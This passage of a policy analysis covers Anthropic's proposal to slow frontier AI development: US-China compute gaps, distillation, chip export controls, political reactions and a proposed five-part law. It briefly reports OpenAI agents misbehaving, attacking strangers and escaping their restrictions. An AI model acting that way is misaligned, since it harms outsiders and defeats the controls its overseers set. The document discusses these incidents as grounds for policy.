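The table assumes that China's speed doesn't depend on America's. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* disputes this. It compares Chinese companies to a cyclist who saves energy by riding close behind the leader. Chinese companies train on American models' outputs, use methods that American companies have already tested, and buy the same training data a few months later for much less. If American companies slow down, Chinese companies get less of this help.

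The research group Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average, counting from public release. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that the top American companies have 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, which should put the American companies about 13 months ahead. It thinks the actual gap is smaller mainly because of distillation, which saves Chinese companies about 6.5 months. By these estimates, the American lead would be roughly twice as long if Chinese companies couldn't distill American models.

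ChinaTalk considers two kinds of slowdown. In one, the government limits what companies can use to build AI, such as compute. The same figures give a rough estimate of how much this would shorten the lead. If a 16-fold advantage is worth 13 months, each of its four doublings is worth a little over three. Halving American companies' compute would eventually shrink the 13 months to just under 10, leaving them about three months ahead if copying still gave China 6.5 months. Cutting their compute by three-quarters would leave no lead. ChinaTalk judges that such limits would shrink the lead but probably not eliminate it.

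In the other, companies keep building new models but test them for longer before release. If they waited six extra months, Chinese companies would lose about six months of new models to learn from, and the gap might not shrink at all. But ChinaTalk points out that this isn't really pacing, because capabilities inside the American companies would grow as fast as before. Amodei's first reason for slowing down was that AI is helping to build AI, and that happens before any release. The option that gives up the least of the lead would therefore do the least about this danger.

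The estimates also depend on how much China gains from copying, and the Institute for Progress had little evidence on this. Anthropic says that new safeguards have cut the data that distillers can collect by 90–99%, but it expects them to find workarounds. Resellers in China offer access to Claude through foreign accounts. A model's hidden reasoning is easier to protect than its programming work, because customers can see the code it writes and the tools it uses. Programming is also where China seems to have copied most and trails least, and it is the skill that matters most for AI that builds AI.

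Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argued that America's advantage in total compute, which he put at 9 to 1, matters far more than a lead of a few months in research, because more compute lets a country run more experiments and more AI workers at once. Parrack, who works at the research organisation Forethought, assumed that a slowdown would be good for safety. He thought a leading American company might have 3.5 times as much compute as a Chinese competitor, which would make its research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. It could therefore match the competitor's speed with under a third of its own compute and use the rest for safety, security and customers.

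The United States would also have more AI at work in its economy and armed forces. Suppose it has 9 units of compute and China has 1, and China puts half of its unit into research. If one American project matched that, the United States would have 8.5 units left for other uses, 17 times as much as China. If three American companies each matched it, the United States would still have 15 times as much left.

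Parrack also doubts that slowing down would lose much time. OpenAI had already lost weeks or months to pauses and a cancelled release, and it had notified more than 100 organisations about misbehaving agents. A steadier pace might avoid some of these setbacks. It would also give companies time to secure their models, which China could otherwise steal to close much of the gap.

His argument is weaker if AI that improves itself makes a small research lead decisive, because nine times as many workers might not make up for much better ones. It is also weaker if the Chinese government pools all its companies' chips while American companies compete. Parrack and ChinaTalk both rely on the compute gap, which export controls help to maintain. In January 2026, when Trump was moving to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China, Amodei called the idea "crazy", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says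 Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026). He told Axios, in an interview summarised by Finviz, that cutting off the supply "gives us the time and the buffer" to deal with AI's dangers. Chip controls do nothing for safety if the leader runs at full speed anyway, but they can let it slow down without losing its lead.

### Support from rivals, refusal from governments

Leaders of other AI companies quickly backed Amodei. Altman agreed on the need for pacing and promised that OpenAI would also let evaluators in, and Musk posted, "Dario is right." Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan, and none of the three men specified a pace. The New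 Indian Express reports that in August the heads of Meta, Nvidia and Musk's own AI company had phoned Trump and killed a proposal for an industry self-regulatory body, because they thought it would entrench the top three companies. Accepting that body would have constrained Musk much more than his post did.

Trump refused, calling the fear of AI a "hoax" and repeating that whoever wins AI wins. His Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that if China took the lead, "nothing else would matter". David Sacks argued that Anthropic and OpenAI needed nobody's permission to slow down, and that the threat of lawsuits already gave companies a reason to prevent misalignment. The New Indian Express answered that lawsuits come only after the harm, and that OpenAI's agents had attacked strangers, who can't protect themselves by choosing another supplier. Sacks's first point applies to one company but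 not to the whole industry. Anthropic could have slowed down alone, but by Amodei's reasoning, less careful companies would then have passed it.

Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sided with Trump. The charge would be fair if the United States slowed down alone for a year or two and China kept its speed, as the table shows. It is much less fair to a plan that includes tighter chip controls, and ChinaTalk's figures suggest that even a moderate slowdown without an agreement would leave some lead. The American Conservative objected instead that heavy rules would crush small companies and leave the market to Anthropic and its established rivals. Amodei later proposed applying the rules only to companies at the frontier, which weakens this objection, but a new company that caught up would still face them.

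China's commerce ministry called the essay proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI". Alberto attributes the phrase "Cold War playbook" to Xi Jinping himself, but Stan traces the official reply to the ministry and to *Global Times*, a state newspaper. *Global Times* also interviewed three Chinese researchers. One of them, Xiang Ligang, said that Amodei admitted he would eventually need China's cooperation, yet asked for restrictions to slow China down and openly sought a wider American lead. Xiang described the plan accurately, though readers may disagree with his conclusion that it was hostile.

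Some American critics had a similar complaint. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agreed that the United States couldn't simply stop while China continued, but thought that Amodei had asserted the danger of a Chinese lead without demonstrating it. He asked which capabilities the lead was in, how large it had to be, and how a slightly better model would lead to military domination when factories, energy and engineers also matter. If AI became powerful enough to make those irrelevant, he saw no reason to assume that the United States would still control it. Anyone who wants a lead has to address this problem of control, and a slowdown is at least an attempt to do so.

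### What followed, from late September to December

Trump's refusal didn't stop his government from talking to China. On 25 September, after he hosted Xi for a state visit, Washington announced a hotline for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". Beijing's statement the next day called the latter an AI dialogue. According to Axios and Reuters, the two sides were due to meet again by November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) applauded the hotline and the encouragement of further cooperation. These were only an opening, since a hotline lets two governments warn each other about accidents but doesn't slow either of them down.

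Four days after that announcement, Trump and six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Amodei says it advocates steps similar to his embedded evaluators. By then, OpenAI had paused training again after another agent escaped its restrictions, and had dropped the planned release of a new model.

Since mid-October, six METR researchers have had much the same access to new Claude models as Anthropic's employees, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*. Amodei had compared such evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. The New Indian Express objects that a bank supervisor works for the regulator, whereas Anthropic invited its evaluators and keeps a narrow power to censor what they publish. Sacks said that METR shared investors and staff with Anthropic.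 The American Conservative says that METR takes no money from AI companies but has received some from Open Philanthropy, and that Anthropic has also hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. If that figure is right, Accenture has a strong financial incentive to please Anthropic. An evaluator appointed and paid by a government would be more convincing to Washington and far more convincing to Beijing.

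On 30 November Amodei published the second part of his essay, in which he again called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states must not build AI first. He asked Congress for a law with five parts, which Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* sets out:

- Companies assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or using it internally, and report serious incidents.
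- Government agencies or licensed testers check models and can block those that pose an unacceptable risk.
- Every frontier company admits embedded evaluators.
- A much more capable model may not help to build later frontier models for its first 60 to 90 days, except in safety work.
- An agency stops companies from training or deploying models above certain levels of capability until safety has improved to match.

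Amodei preferred such thresholds to a cap on compute, but proposed no values for them. Anthropic began its own waiting period, which lasts only 14 days. It also put off training its next model for at least six weeks, moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, and held back general releases of new frontier models until it got better at detecting misuse.

Amodei called the six weeks "very substantial". They amount to between 12% and 23% of a six-to-12-month lead over China, about the share he had been willing to give up in 2025. The waiting period in his proposed law could use up more. A company that trained two models covered by the law each year would wait four to six months in total, though it would lose less time than that because its staff and older models could keep working. If the lead is only six months, such a law could use up a good part of it every year, and keeping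 the lead would require China to be slower or bound by the same rule.

Anthropic's delay also did not slow other American companies. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, Freedom Bunker reports. Still, Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, according to Michael Parekh (2026), who writes the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*. Investors may have expected rules that would bind Anthropic's competitors as well.

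Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, called the proposal "Skynet with a press office", after the murderous AI in the *Terminator* films. He complained that Amodei had thought about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who could switch it off. Others found the plan too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Mowshowitz, who had criticised Anthropic for racing, agreed with Amodei that the American lead was large enough to allow reasonable precautions, and supported the three chip bills that Amodei wanted Congress to pass. Punto Informatico thinks a law has a better chance in the new Congress, where Democrats have a majority, but Trump could veto it.

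### Do chip controls make an agreement more likely?

Amodei's plan needs China's cooperation for any slowdown longer than the democracies' lead, and it needs chip controls to protect that lead until China cooperates. The plan therefore depends heavily on whether the controls make cooperation more or less likely.

The New Indian Express applies the model by Roussel and colleagues, in which the leader may pause while the laggard races for the chance to overtake. According to the article, this situation ends when the laggard becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, not when its supply of chips falls. Earlier calculations from the same model largely support this. A wider gap made the laggard much less likely to win, but only a greater fear of catastrophe made it pause. Chip controls could therefore make a rival's refusal less dangerous without making the rival more willing to agree. Smith argued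 in September that China's leaders need to be properly scared of AI, and on this model that would do more to bring about an agreement than withholding any number of chips.

Falcucci, a policy adviser, thinks that putting the controls first and calling China a "grave danger" will make talks harder. In *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, he cites a study which found that negative descriptions of an adversary make the public less willing to cooperate with it against a common threat, though he acknowledges that the study didn't cover the leaders who would negotiate. The hotline was announced only 11 days after Beijing denounced Amodei's essay, so harsh words from a company chief evidently didn't prevent a first step. But Washington had been loosening its chip controls at the time, so the hotline doesn't show what Beijing would sign under the tighter controls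 that Amodei wants.

*How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026), a Lawfare article, argues that China will never accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, so the United States should be ready to threaten to throttle China's AI progress and to drop the threat in exchange for a mutual slowdown. Amodei, however, wants to coordinate with China "while also holding the line on export controls". His plan rules out easing the controls, which is probably the most valuable thing Washington could offer Beijing for a slowdown. If China would face the same restrictions whether or not it slowed down, the controls give it no reason to do so.

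In *How To Manage Tech Competition with China*, the political scientist McFaul favors a policy between containment and cooperation. He would deny China technology that threatens American security but preserve most other trade and some contact between American and Chinese AI researchers. He notes that China's dependence on foreign trade makes a war, such as an invasion of Taiwan, more expensive for it. Under such a policy, Beijing would still have something to lose by leaving talks, even with chip controls in place.

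How much chip controls hinder an agreement also depends on what the agreement covers. Amodei described four levels of agreement with China, from a ban on using AI to make biological weapons up to a full pause. Such a ban doesn't require either country to accept its place in the race, so China could sign it while under chip controls. A speed limit on AI that improves itself, one of the higher levels, is much harder. Amodei compared it to the nuclear arms talks of the 1970s, but those capped missiles, which satellites can count. The New Indian Express points out that from outside, a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks like one answering questions about recipes. Inspectors would have to go inside, and China would be letting them in while the United States openly tried to widen its lead.
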